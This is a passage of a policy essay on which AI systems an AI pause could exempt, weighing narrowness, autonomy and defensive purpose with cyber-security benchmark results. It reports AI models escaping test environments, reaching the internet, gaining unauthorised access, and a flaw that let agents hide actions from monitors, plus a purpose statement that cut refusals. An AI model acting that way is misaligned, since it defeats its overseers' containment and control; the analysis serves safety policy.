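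A narrow system that writes attacks on hospital software faces slightly stricter treatment under the tiers. If it works without supervision, it is strong in two properties and belongs in RT-2. An unsupervised narrow system that finds and repairs the flaws those attacks exploit also belongs in RT-2, because the tiers are based on the number of strong properties. The difference between the two systems has to be addressed later, in the safety case.

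### A narrow product made from a general model

Many narrow products now begin as general models, and Aguirre expects this to continue. He suggests that a developer with a fixed compute budget might use half of it for general training and the other half for training on a small range of tasks. The resulting model would be superhuman at those tasks and have near-human general intelligence.

Such a product doesn't fit his narrow safe harbour very well. Its developers designed it for a limited set of tasks, but its scope isn't limited while it keeps its general abilities. A security company could hide those abilities by accepting only source code as input and returning only a patch. That might work while the model runs on the company's own computers, although an attacker could try hiding instructions in the source code. If the company sells the model itself to hospitals, any buyer can remove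 the restriction.

Aguirre's definition of a passive system already covers this kind of change, because it requires that the system's ability to act stay very limited "even under modest modification". His definition of a narrow system has no such phrase and would be much stronger with one.

In a brief on AI licensing, ControlAI proposes licensing these products separately, through an application licence for developers who build on a model that already has a licence. The licence would be used to check that their modifications comply with safety rules, particularly when the modifications make the model more capable. A small security company would therefore need permission for its product even if the government had already approved the underlying model, unless the company qualified for the automatic approval that ControlAI would give some applicants.

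### Cutting skills out of a model

A developer can try to make a product narrow in ability, and not just labeled as narrow, by removing the skills it doesn't need. One method is unlearning, which trains a model further so that it loses some knowledge or skills but keeps the rest.

Barez and colleagues warned in 2025 that capabilities are hard to define, hard to trace to particular training data and hard to remove without side effects. Deeb and Roger (2025) tested whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model. They took models that had undergone unlearning on a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the others, which nobody could have guessed from the ones supplied. The retraining restored 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

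Facts may behave differently from broad skills such as programming, so the 88% figure doesn't carry over directly. But the method makes a good test for an exemption. An inspector could retrain a supposedly narrow model on a small sample of the forbidden skill and see how much of the rest of that skill returned.

Pruning is more drastic, because it deletes parts of the network. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, summarises experiments that compared pruning a general model with distilling it. The researchers first trained the model with group lasso, a penalty that pushes whole groups of parameters towards zero. This tends to leave the wanted skill in fewer groups, so they could delete the others with less damage. Pruning after this step consistently beat distillation at producing compact, specialised models. According to IAIFI, this is because distillation does not explicitly separate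 a model's skills, which makes it difficult to keep some and drop the rest.

IAIFI thinks pruning may offer a way to make narrow models with fewer dangerous capabilities. An exemption should depend on how hard it is to restore the deleted skills, not just on the model's size, since a small model can still relearn them. A pruned model is meaningfully narrow if restoring its deleted skills takes nearly as much compute as training a new model, but if it takes only an afternoon on one chip, the model is still general and the exemption should not cover it.

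The same experiments raise a bigger problem for a narrow exemption. Developers probably can't skip broad training if they want the best performance on complex tasks, because hard skills build on easier ones. A model trained only on the hard task may learn it slowly or not at all. The best narrow patching tool might therefore have to start as a general model that knows about programming, networks and English.

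During a pause, defenders could still start from an existing general model and prune it. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training leaves a fair amount of room for that. This approach would not help if the tool needed a better general model than any that exists.

Pruning also can't resolve the dual-use problem. A developer could remove a patching system's knowledge of chemistry and its ability to persuade, but not its ability to trigger software flaws.

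### Narrow models that gain wider skills

Some models start out narrow and become more general as their developers make them larger. GPT-4's developers trained it to predict text, and it acquired abilities they had neither planned nor foreseen. Evo 2's skill with mutations is a milder example. Aguirre concedes in a note that pushing hard on one of his three properties tends to raise the others.

Self-driving cars show how a system built for one task can become more general. Driving is nominally one task, and Aguirre says a fairly small system can do it with fair reliability. Making it reliable enough for public roads takes extensive knowledge of the world, such as that a child may follow a ball into the street. A carmaker that keeps improving its system may have to teach it more and more about things other than driving. A system that also explains its decisions in words generates language,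 and with enough compute it meets both of the Commission's indications of a general-purpose model.

Aguirre's tiers could miss such a change. A biology model in RT-1 needs no registration before training, so no authority would be watching when a larger version gained enough new skills to belong in RT-2. The developer might notice only after training, too late for a pause on RT-2 models to prevent it. The Commission's output test would also miss the change if the model generated only DNA sequences, although the Commission could still decide that the model showed significant generality.

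A drafter can reduce this risk by exempting a particular version of a system instead of a product line. The exemption would lapse when the developer trained a substantially larger version, and inspectors would test partly trained copies for skills outside the declared task. This would delay the makers of large protein models somewhat. Retesting the hospital's cancer classifier would take a few minutes, because the new version would still return a single number.

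## Drawing the line by autonomy

A pause could allow AI that answers questions and stop AI that acts. People who fear losing control of AI mostly fear what it might do unsupervised, and a system that only answers leaves every action to a person. The rule would also avoid some arguments about generality. Nobody would need to decide whether Evo 2 is narrow if all it does is return a DNA sequence when a biologist asks for one.

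### Tools and agents

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised the organisation that later became MIRI, partly for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. *Tools versus agents*, a blog post about his criticism, quotes his definitions. Both kinds of AI use data to calculate which action would maximise a chosen quantity. An agent then executes that action, while a tool gives its user a readable summary of the action, its probable effects along the way and other actions that would also score well.

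Holden Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. In a passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he wrote that it plans routes far better than he could. The driver still decides whether to follow them. A more ambitious tool, asked how to prevent human suffering, might return two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. The user could reject the first plan, whereas an agent might already have started carrying it out.

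Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. His main worry was that people can only choose safely between plans they understand. Drivers can judge a route because they know what a road is and mostly care about arriving soon. A plan to cure all diseases might have thousands of steps, and the tool would have to choose which consequences to mention. Choosing well would require a good grasp of what people value, which is much of the problem a tool was supposed to avoid.

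This objection is weaker for many defensive tools. A software patch may be a few lines long, and a programmer can read and test it. A vaccine goes through trials whether a person or a computer designed it.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that agents will outperform tools even if tools are safer. One reason is speed, since a program that advises a human trader will lose to one that trades by itself in milliseconds. The other is that acting helps a system learn and reason, because an agent can choose which data to look at next, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a problem. A flaw-finder that can run a program and see what breaks will usually learn more than one that can only read the code.

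Branwen's forecast has held up well, because AI companies now routinely train their best models to use tools and run code. But the forecast is about competition, and a pause could forbid what competition rewards, as governments often do. The pause would still have to deal with the temptation to cheat, which grows with the performance gap between agents and tools.

### Bounded services and Scientist AI

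Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, suggested a way to get most of the benefits of agents without building one powerful agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with limited resources and then stops. One service might design a circuit and another check the design. Together the services could do whatever a single superintelligent agent could, including developing new services, but none would need long-term goals of its own.

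Drexler's AI services may take actions, as long as each task has an end. This would suit the patching system, because its developers could assign search, repair and testing to separate services. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, similarly recommends combining AI components with ordinary software so that people can monitor how the parts work together.

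Since 2019, developers have mostly built general models instead, because it is easier to train one model and give it many jobs. A company could still divide the work into bounded tasks, but if the same model does all of them, it may repeat its own mistake when it checks a repair it wrote. Drexler's framework is also hard to reconcile with a pause, because a service that develops other services is automated AI research, the activity that the AI companies' employees most wanted the power to slow.

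In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, and his co-authors return to the idea of AI that only answers questions. They propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities rather than a single confident answer. Developers would train the system to explain the world, without giving it goals to pursue in it.

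Researchers could use a Scientist AI to suggest hypotheses, and developers could use it as a guardrail on agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

OpenAI has since built a monitoring system that does a similar job by other means. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for signs such as data theft or unauthorised access. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Such a guardrail makes an agent safer, but the guarded system is still an agent, so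 a rule against AI that acts would stop it with or without the guardrail. Anyone with access to a Scientist AI could also ask it for the best next action, carry that action out and ask again.

### The "passive" safe harbour

Aguirre anticipated some of this in his liability scheme, where passive AI qualifies for a safe harbour. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* define a passive system as one with very limited ability to act or perform complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement and control, and require it to stay that way "even under modest modification". A passive system can be general and highly intelligent, and Aguirre is happy for companies to build "oracles" of that kind.

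Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" more broadly than Karnofsky does. An auction bot that bids without human approval is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, but Aguirre counts it as a tool because it is neither general nor especially capable.

The condition about modification closes an obvious loophole. Without it, a company could disconnect an agent from its web browser and command line, sell it as passive and let customers reconnect them. But the condition also catches models that nobody built as agents, because a programmer can turn a question-answering model into an agent as follows:

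1. The programmer writes a short program that sends the model a goal, such as finding out why a server is slow, and a list of the commands available.
2. The model returns a line of text that names a command.
3. The program runs that command on a real computer.
4. The program adds the result to the text so far, sends it all back to the model and asks what to do next.
5. The program repeats this until the model's answer is that the job is finished.

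A program can run a model in a loop, carrying out its answers and feeding the results back as new prompts. The model still only answers questions, and its parameters never change. Auto-GPT, a free program released in March 2023, did this with GPT-4 within weeks of the model's launch.

Auto-GPT often got stuck, which may be why Aguirre can list GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 12% of such tasks, while one that is right 99% of the time will finish about 82%. A developer could therefore turn a poor agent into a good one just by improving the model's answers. This makes a better general model less likely to stay passive under modest modification.

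To use Aguirre's condition in a pause, a drafter would have to define "modest". The definition might cover any software that a competent programmer could write in a week, plus a small amount of retraining. An inspector could then spend a week trying to build an agent from the model and give it a long task. A good general language model would almost certainly fail this test, while a cancer classifier would easily pass because it outputs only a single probability, which can't be turned into a plan.

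The developer of a general model could instead try to qualify for an exemption by limiting how people use its service. If the parameters stay on the company's computers, staff can look for long chains of requests where each includes the result of the last, and cut them off. A determined user could evade this by spreading the requests over several accounts. If the company or a thief publishes the parameters, the company can no longer enforce the limit at all.

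"Direct human involvement and control" also needs a definition. If a system proposes 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day, the person approving them has about 14 seconds for each. That person is involved but would have little control over anything complicated.

### What defenders lose

Requiring a person to approve every action would make automated patching nearly useless. Much of the work consists of failed attempts, and waiting matters a lot at some steps but hardly at all at others.

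| Step | Could it wait for a person? |
|---|---|
| Choose which program to examine | Yes; one decision covers a whole search |
| Try inputs until one breaks the program | Not between attempts, which may number in the thousands |
| Trigger the flaw again to confirm it | Yes, though in an isolated copy there is little to approve |
| Write a repair | Yes; the repair is only text until somebody uses it |
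| Test the repair and revise it | Not between attempts |
| Accept the repair | Yes; a bad repair could break the program |
| Install it on working machines | Usually, but not for long if an attack has begun |

If a search takes 10,000 attempts and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals take 83 hours, or about two working weeks. Approving the whole search once, on an isolated copy of the program, takes a few minutes. The rule would therefore hinder such searches much less if it let agents act freely inside the copy and required permission before anything left it.

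Delays at the later steps depend on how many people are available. If the system writes 40 repairs a day and the staff can check 10, 900 are waiting after a month. Suppose attackers with similar tools have a 2% chance each day of finding any particular flaw. If a repair waits 30 days, the risk that they find the flaw first is about 45%. Publishing the repair makes the remaining delay more dangerous, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. An automated system may do that in hours, long before a hospital that is slow to update has installed the repair.

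Restricting AI causes only part of this delay. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity action plan* lists inconsistent patching and ageing systems among defenders' longstanding weaknesses. Some protective work can also proceed at a human pace. Aguirre suggests a national programme in which AI tools help rewrite existing software to be verifiably secure, which would remove many flaws before attackers found them.

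Defenders have the least time once an attack is under way. An attacking agent that acts once every ten seconds can take 900 actions while the defenders spend two and a half hours deciding what to do. But the first responses can be simple, such as disconnecting a machine or blocking an address. A drafter could let software take reversible actions from a fixed list without approval, and most of those actions need nothing close to a frontier model.

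A defensive exemption for agents confined to an isolated copy of software could also cover agents that develop attacks. Confinement seems a good basis for the exemption because defenders can copy their own software, while attackers must eventually reach somebody else's network. However, attackers can copy the same software if it is commercially or freely available. Their agent could develop a working attack without leaving the copy, and a person could then launch it. The confinement may also fail. Aguirre would require developers of autonomous systems to state the probability that a system exceeds its limits and to justify that number. In 2026, the largest AI companies learned that they understood this probability poorly.

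### The companies' pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

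For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. Defensive work got no general exemption. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure environments first, but it applied its strictest security rules to all cyber-related work, whatever the purpose, so a team testing a patching tool would have faced them too.

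The September pause followed the line between answering and acting more closely. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to be searching a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic safety switch failed to trigger and that staff took two and a half hours after the alert to stop the run by hand. Under the procedure OpenAI had announced in August, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

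OpenAI had relied on a safety case that assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. It paused all other training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and done more testing, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Under that wording, the same models could still answer questions without tools and weaker models could still use tools, but there was no exception for defence.

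OpenAI nevertheless relied on AI agents to end the pause. It had teams of them try to break out of its restricted environments, and they succeeded. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI does not identify the agents' models in the statement. If they were its most capable models, it made an exception to its own pause, and if they were weaker, the pause never covered them. Either way, a ban on all AI agents would have forbidden the tests.

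The exercise also led OpenAI to a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. Brotli's developers had fixed the fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they released one after OpenAI told them. The agents' work was useful because it showed that the existing fix was urgent, but people still had to publish and install it.

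Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, with internet access blocked. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses they had found in a review earlier that year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

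Anthropic drew its line around particular activities. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The company had deliberately run the models without cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic then paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests of them. For several weeks, it also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

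OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of Anthropic's announcement on 31 August. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand or update the monitoring. Anthropic made no general exemption for protective work either. Cyber evaluations help a developer learn how dangerous a model is before release, but they also require the model to attempt attacks, so it made sense to pause them.

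By December 2026, OpenAI's halt had ended and Anthropic's mostly had. The newer restraints use criteria other than autonomy. Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety progress. Smaller-scale internal research continues. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

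One of Anthropic's new measures contains a defensive exemption. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making the next generation more capable. During those days it will still use the model for security and safety research if it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic describes the measure as a trial. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days. The longer wait would make the exemption matter more, and so increase the temptation to describe capability research as security research.

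UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders responded to Amodei within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such a limit would restrict intelligence, but an agent below it could still act on its own.

### The six test systems and autonomy

The table uses a strict version of this line. A new system is exempt only if it couldn't do long tasks unsupervised even after modest modification.

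| System | What it returns or does | What a modest modification could add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer classifier | A probability | Automatic booking of a follow-up scan | Exempt |
| AlphaFold | A protein's shape | A place in an automated search for drugs, which other software directs | Exempt |
| ESM3 and Evo 2 | Biological sequences and predictions | A link to laboratory machines, which other software directs | Probably exempt |
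| Automated patching system | Searches, attacks a test copy, repairs and tests | Nothing; it already acts | Stopped, unless agents may act in isolated copies |
| Frontier model for vetted defenders | Answers, or actions if the developer supplies tools | A loop that any user can write | Stopped; an answer-only service might qualify if the developer could enforce the limit |
| gpt-oss-120B | Answers | A loop that anyone can write | Stopped, though existing copies remain |

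The line also stops new self-driving systems, so a drafter who wanted to allow them would need a second exemption for narrow systems that act. That exemption might also allow a narrow patching system and a narrow system for attacking hospitals.

An autonomy line is much more permissive in biology, where it would exempt even a system that redesigns viruses to escape vaccines, as long as the system only returns a sequence and a person does the laboratory work. It would therefore leave some of the most dangerous biological tools legal while stopping useful cyber defences.

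## Drawing the line by domain and defensive purpose

A line drawn by autonomy takes no account of what a system is for. A drafter who wants to help defenders could write protection into the exemption itself, using one of three rules:

- A **field** rule exempts all AI in an area such as medicine or driving.
- A **function** rule exempts AI that does a listed job, such as detecting tumours, patching software or treating disease.
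- A **purpose** rule exempts AI that its developer or user declares to be for defence.

### What an inspector could check

Under a field rule, an inspector can check which field a system belongs to by examining its training data, inputs, outputs, and customers. A model trained on road footage that returns steering commands is plainly a driving system. But a field can include harmful work. Driving includes fairly little, whereas medicine includes the drug-design model that generated biochemical weapons, and cybersecurity includes tools for breaking into networks. Field rules therefore suit driving much better than medicine and cybersecurity, where defenders most need help, although MIRI's drafts name medical technology as one of their exemptions.

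In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues for exempting medicine and recommends giving biologists and chemists powerful tools instead of building AI to replace them. He also warns that a tool, such as a chainsaw, is not inherently safe, which an exemption based only on field does not take into account.

Under a function rule, an inspector can test whether a product does its job. She could give a patching system 100 programs with known flaws, count the repairs that work, and confirm that the system returns only repairs. She would find it much harder to show that the model inside it can do nothing else.

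Under a purpose rule, she has little to examine except people's declarations of purpose. Contracts and usage logs might support a declaration, but neither exists before training. An experiment on AI agents shows how easy it can be to declare a purpose. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model on security tasks in two harnesses, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. In OpenAI's own coding harness, o3 refused 14.1% of the time. It refused 0.37% of the time in the researchers' harness, where the instructions included a statement that it was helping a cybersecurity expert with a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws). The researchers suspect that this wording made the difference, and a criminal could type the same words.

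### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Whether a function rule can work for cyber defence depends on how many of a defender's steps an attacker also needs.

| Step | Does a defender need it? | Does an attacker need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find a suspected flaw | Yes | Yes |
| Trigger it, for example with an input that crashes the program | Usually, to prove that the flaw is real and to test the repair | Yes |
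| Turn the crash into control of the program | Rarely, except to judge how urgent the repair is | Yes, to take over a machine |
| Combine several flaws into a complete attack | Only for authorised testing | Often |
| Find the cause and write a repair | Yes | No |
| Attack the repaired program again | Yes, to catch an incomplete repair | Yes, if the target has installed the repair |
| Check that the program still works | Yes | No |

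The most promising place to draw the line is between triggering a flaw and using it to take control. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic make a similar distinction in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026). They were less concerned about Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find complex flaws than about its ability to turn flaws into the parts of an attack and combine them. Anthropic limited access to the model largely because of that second ability.

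Models have differed widely in how far they get through this sequence. Anthropic ran each model once at each of about 7,000 entry points and graded the resulting crashes on a five-tier scale, with full control of the program at the top. Claude Opus 4.6 caused about 250 crashes in the lowest two tiers but only one in the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the lowest two tiers and took full control of ten fully patched targets. So for a time there was a model, Opus 4.6, that was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them.

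Anthropic did not set out to close that gap. It says the new abilities emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at patching. Developers who improve a model's ability to patch software are therefore likely to improve its ability to attack software too, unless they find a way to separate the two skills.

The distinction between triggering a flaw and taking control also fails for some kinds of flaw. One flaw in BountyBench let any user of a web service delete another customer's project, because the program never checked who made the request. Triggering that flaw carries out the attack. A rule that allowed triggering but forbade taking control would work for many memory errors, but it would not stop attacks that exploit missing permission checks.

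### Is any system good at patching and bad at attacking?

The largest contest for defensive systems was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 in language-model credit. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the flaws and patched 43. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152.

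DARPA's scoring favoured defence. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest by a different group from BountyBench's, reports that a patch earned three to six points, while an input that triggered a flaw earned one or two. In the semifinal, a team had to trigger a flaw before it got credit for a patch. The organisers dropped that condition for the final because it penalised systems that were good at patching but weak at discovery. Three teams' systems tried to patch some flaws they had not triggered, but limited such patches because they were risky. Although patches earned more points, all seven teams built systems that both found and patched flaws.

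BountyBench directly compares how well AI agents attack and patch software. It uses 25 real systems with 40 flaws, for which organisations had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. In one task, an agent had to find a flaw and write a working attack. In the others, it received a description of a particular flaw and had to exploit or patch it. A patch counted if it stopped an attack prepared in advance and the software still passed its tests. Agents had up to three attempts.

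Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, using newer models and 209 publicly known memory flaws. An attack counted as successful if it reproduced the observable signs of the flaw, such as a crash, which is much easier than taking over a machine. A repair counted as successful if it suppressed those signs.

| Experiment | Model and harness | Successful attacks | Successful patches |
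|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | o3 in OpenAI's coding harness | 47.5% | 90% |
| BountyBench | o3 in the researchers' harness | 37.5% | 35% |
| BountyBench | o4-mini in OpenAI's coding harness | 32.5% | 90% |
| BountyBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's coding harness | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| BountyBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the researchers' harness | 67.5% | 60% |
| Heldt and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 96% | 85% |
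| Heldt and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 57% |
| Heldt and colleagues | GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 84% |

o4-mini patched nearly three times as many flaws as it exploited, which is the kind of result a drafter would want from an exempt model, but the results for o3 suggest that this lead does not come from the model itself. In OpenAI's coding harness, o3 was far better at patching than at attacking, while in the researchers' harness it was about equally good at both. BountyBench suggests that the coding harnesses may have helped because they include tools for reading and editing files. Refusals probably also lowered the attack scores of OpenAI's agents. Anybody with access to the model can change the harness, so an inspector who certified o4-mini as defensive would be relying on a setup that users could replace.

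The newer results are less favourable to defence. Two of the three models in Heldt and colleagues' comparison successfully attacked more flaws than they repaired. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more than it attacked, but the difference was small enough to be chance. It made only three fewer repairs than GPT-5.5 while succeeding at 40 fewer attacks, which is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to separate the two skills. It is still a strong attacker, though, having succeeded against 161 of the 209 flaws.

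Heldt and colleagues also tested seven systems in five software environments whose flaws had no public solution, which made it harder for models to succeed from memory. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 for attack and 0.23 for repair, a lean towards repair that mainly reflects low scores on both. Because the two roles have different success criteria, the scores are better for spotting a pattern than for measuring the gap between attack and repair.

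The clearest separation between defensive and offensive ability came from a type of flaw, not from a particular model. In one set of cryptographic tasks, six systems averaged 0.75 for repairing broken or risky algorithms and zero for attacking them. This makes sense because a programmer can replace a weak cipher with a standard one without knowing how to break the weak one. A drafter could therefore exempt tools that replace risky components with safe ones. This would give attackers much less than exempting tools that hunt for flaws, though it would also leave many flaws in place.

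Anthropic has tried to separate the skills through training. It said it had experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities, ITPro reports. thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks but more capable overall. In the experiment by Heldt and colleagues, Opus 4.7 repaired far fewer flaws than it successfully attacked. For one class of memory error, all 20 of its attacks succeeded but only 11 of its repairs did. Nobody has published scores for an Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction, so the training may not have caused this gap, but it did not produce a model that is good at repairs and bad at attacks.

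### Why a good patch needs an attacker

A drafter might accept this and exempt only the steps that attackers don't need, namely writing a repair and checking that the program still works, but this would make the repairs worse.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 patching agents on 213 tasks. The best three passed more than 97% of the tasks when the only test was whether the original crash still occurred. When the researchers tried other crashing inputs, the pass rates fell to between 75% and 82%. When they also checked that the program still behaved correctly on ordinary inputs, the agents had solved only about half of the tasks. Many agents had blocked the crash where it appeared without fixing its cause. In one earlier case, a fault in a compiler (the part that translates a program before it runs) caused a later crash. The agent added a check where the crash occurred,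 but the compiler still produced faulty code.

Heldt and colleagues let an attacking agent read each repair and try again. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. That figure overstates the attacker's skill, because a repair that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker, and the rounds were not independent. In a separate count, another attack succeeded in 92 of 524 tests after the defender had stopped the original one.

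In the AI Cyber Challenge, the more accurate teams tended to test repairs against several inputs that triggered the bug, keep feeding the repaired program unusual inputs, or have a model criticise the patch. The first two methods are attacks on the defender's own software. A rule that exempts patching tools by function therefore has to allow some attacks of this kind, or it will exempt tools that produce unreliable patches.

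The newest test of repair gives more encouraging results on quality. In November 2026, *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents 250 tasks in which they had to find and repair flaws without being told what was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 64%. The cheap open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 58%, at about four cents an attempt, so useful patching does not always need the best model.

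However, attackers have the advantage of needing only one flaw, while defenders have to repair them all. If a program had five separate flaws and a tool had a 67% chance of repairing each one, it would repair all five only about 14% of the time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also point out that an attack's success is self-evident, while a defence's is not. An inspector can therefore learn quickly that a system attacks well, but needs a large and careful set of tests to learn that it defends well.

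### Medicine, vaccines and training data

In biology, the overlap between protection and attack varies more from one function to another. Detecting outbreaks in hospital records or sewage samples and diagnosing patients give an attacker very little help. Vaccine design overlaps more with attack, because researchers want to know how the immune system recognises a virus and how the virus might change to escape, and the same knowledge could help somebody make a virus more dangerous.

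A function rule could therefore exempt outbreak detection and diagnosis with little risk, and treat the design of new biological sequences separately. This is better than a field rule for medicine, which would exempt all three. But the function rule would delay some treatments as well as some weapons, because designing a therapeutic protein is the same kind of task as designing a toxin.

A drafter could instead define the exemption by training data, which an inspector can sample before training starts. Evo 2's developers, for example, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. But Black and colleagues found in 2025 that further training on viruses that infect humans restored some of the missing ability.

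That result has strengthened the case for controlling the data as well as the model. In February 2026, researchers proposed in the journal *Science* that governments sort biological data into "Biosecurity Data Levels", much as laboratories have safety levels. Most data would stay open, and the strictest controls would apply to data that could teach a model how changes to a virus affect dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads. Approved researchers could still work with that data in secure computing environments.

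Controls like these address the weakness in Evo 2's exclusion, because someone who wants to restore a missing ability needs the missing data. They work best for unpublished data, since nobody can recall data that is already public. The drafter of a pause could exempt biological models trained without controlled data and require permission for the others. This would hinder vaccine laboratories, which often need the restricted data.

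The same approach would probably fail for software. A developer could leave descriptions of past attacks out of the training data, but Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that much of a model's skill at attacking software comes from being good at programming. To remove that ability, the developer would have to leave out the code too, and the model could no longer write patches.

### Purpose belongs to the user

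A more basic objection to purpose rules is that an inspector cannot determine a model's purpose by examining the model. The same output can be used for attack or defense. BountyBench describes offensive agents as a hacking tool for attackers and a testing tool for defenders, and gives as one reason for publishing the work that it adds little risk to what was already available.

Even a patch can help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack in hours instead of weeks. If a model's purpose depends on its user, a drafter should regulate the people who use models instead of trying to classify the models.

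Supporters of an exemption can reply that intentions matter less if a function helps defenders more than attackers even when everyone has it. Patching arguably does, because one corrected release protects every user who installs it, and a software company can run a patching tool on a program before releasing it, when outsiders have nothing to attack. The case is stronger for outbreak detection, because an early warning gives hospitals time to prepare and gives an attacker almost nothing to use.

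DARPA acted on this reasoning when it had all seven finalists release their systems as open-source software. The finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in real software by the following March, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But their systems also found 11 of the planted flaws without patching them, and a criminal could run the same software on somebody else's program and keep any flaws it found. Sharing such a tool favours defenders only if they run it first, it repairs most of what it finds, and users install the repairs promptly.

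MIRI doubts that defences against biological weapons can keep up with the weapons themselves. That is a good reason not to rely on defence instead of a pause, but a weak reason to deny outbreak detection an exemption during one, because detection would still save lives and would not make weapons easier to build.

A drafter could turn the reply into a test by exempting a function only if defenders gain more than attackers when both have the tool. Heldt and colleagues' method, which scores a system as both attacker and defender on the same flaws, would be a good start. Inspectors would have to repeat it for each new model and harness. They would also need to know how quickly users install patches, which no test of the model can measure.

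### The six test systems under each rule

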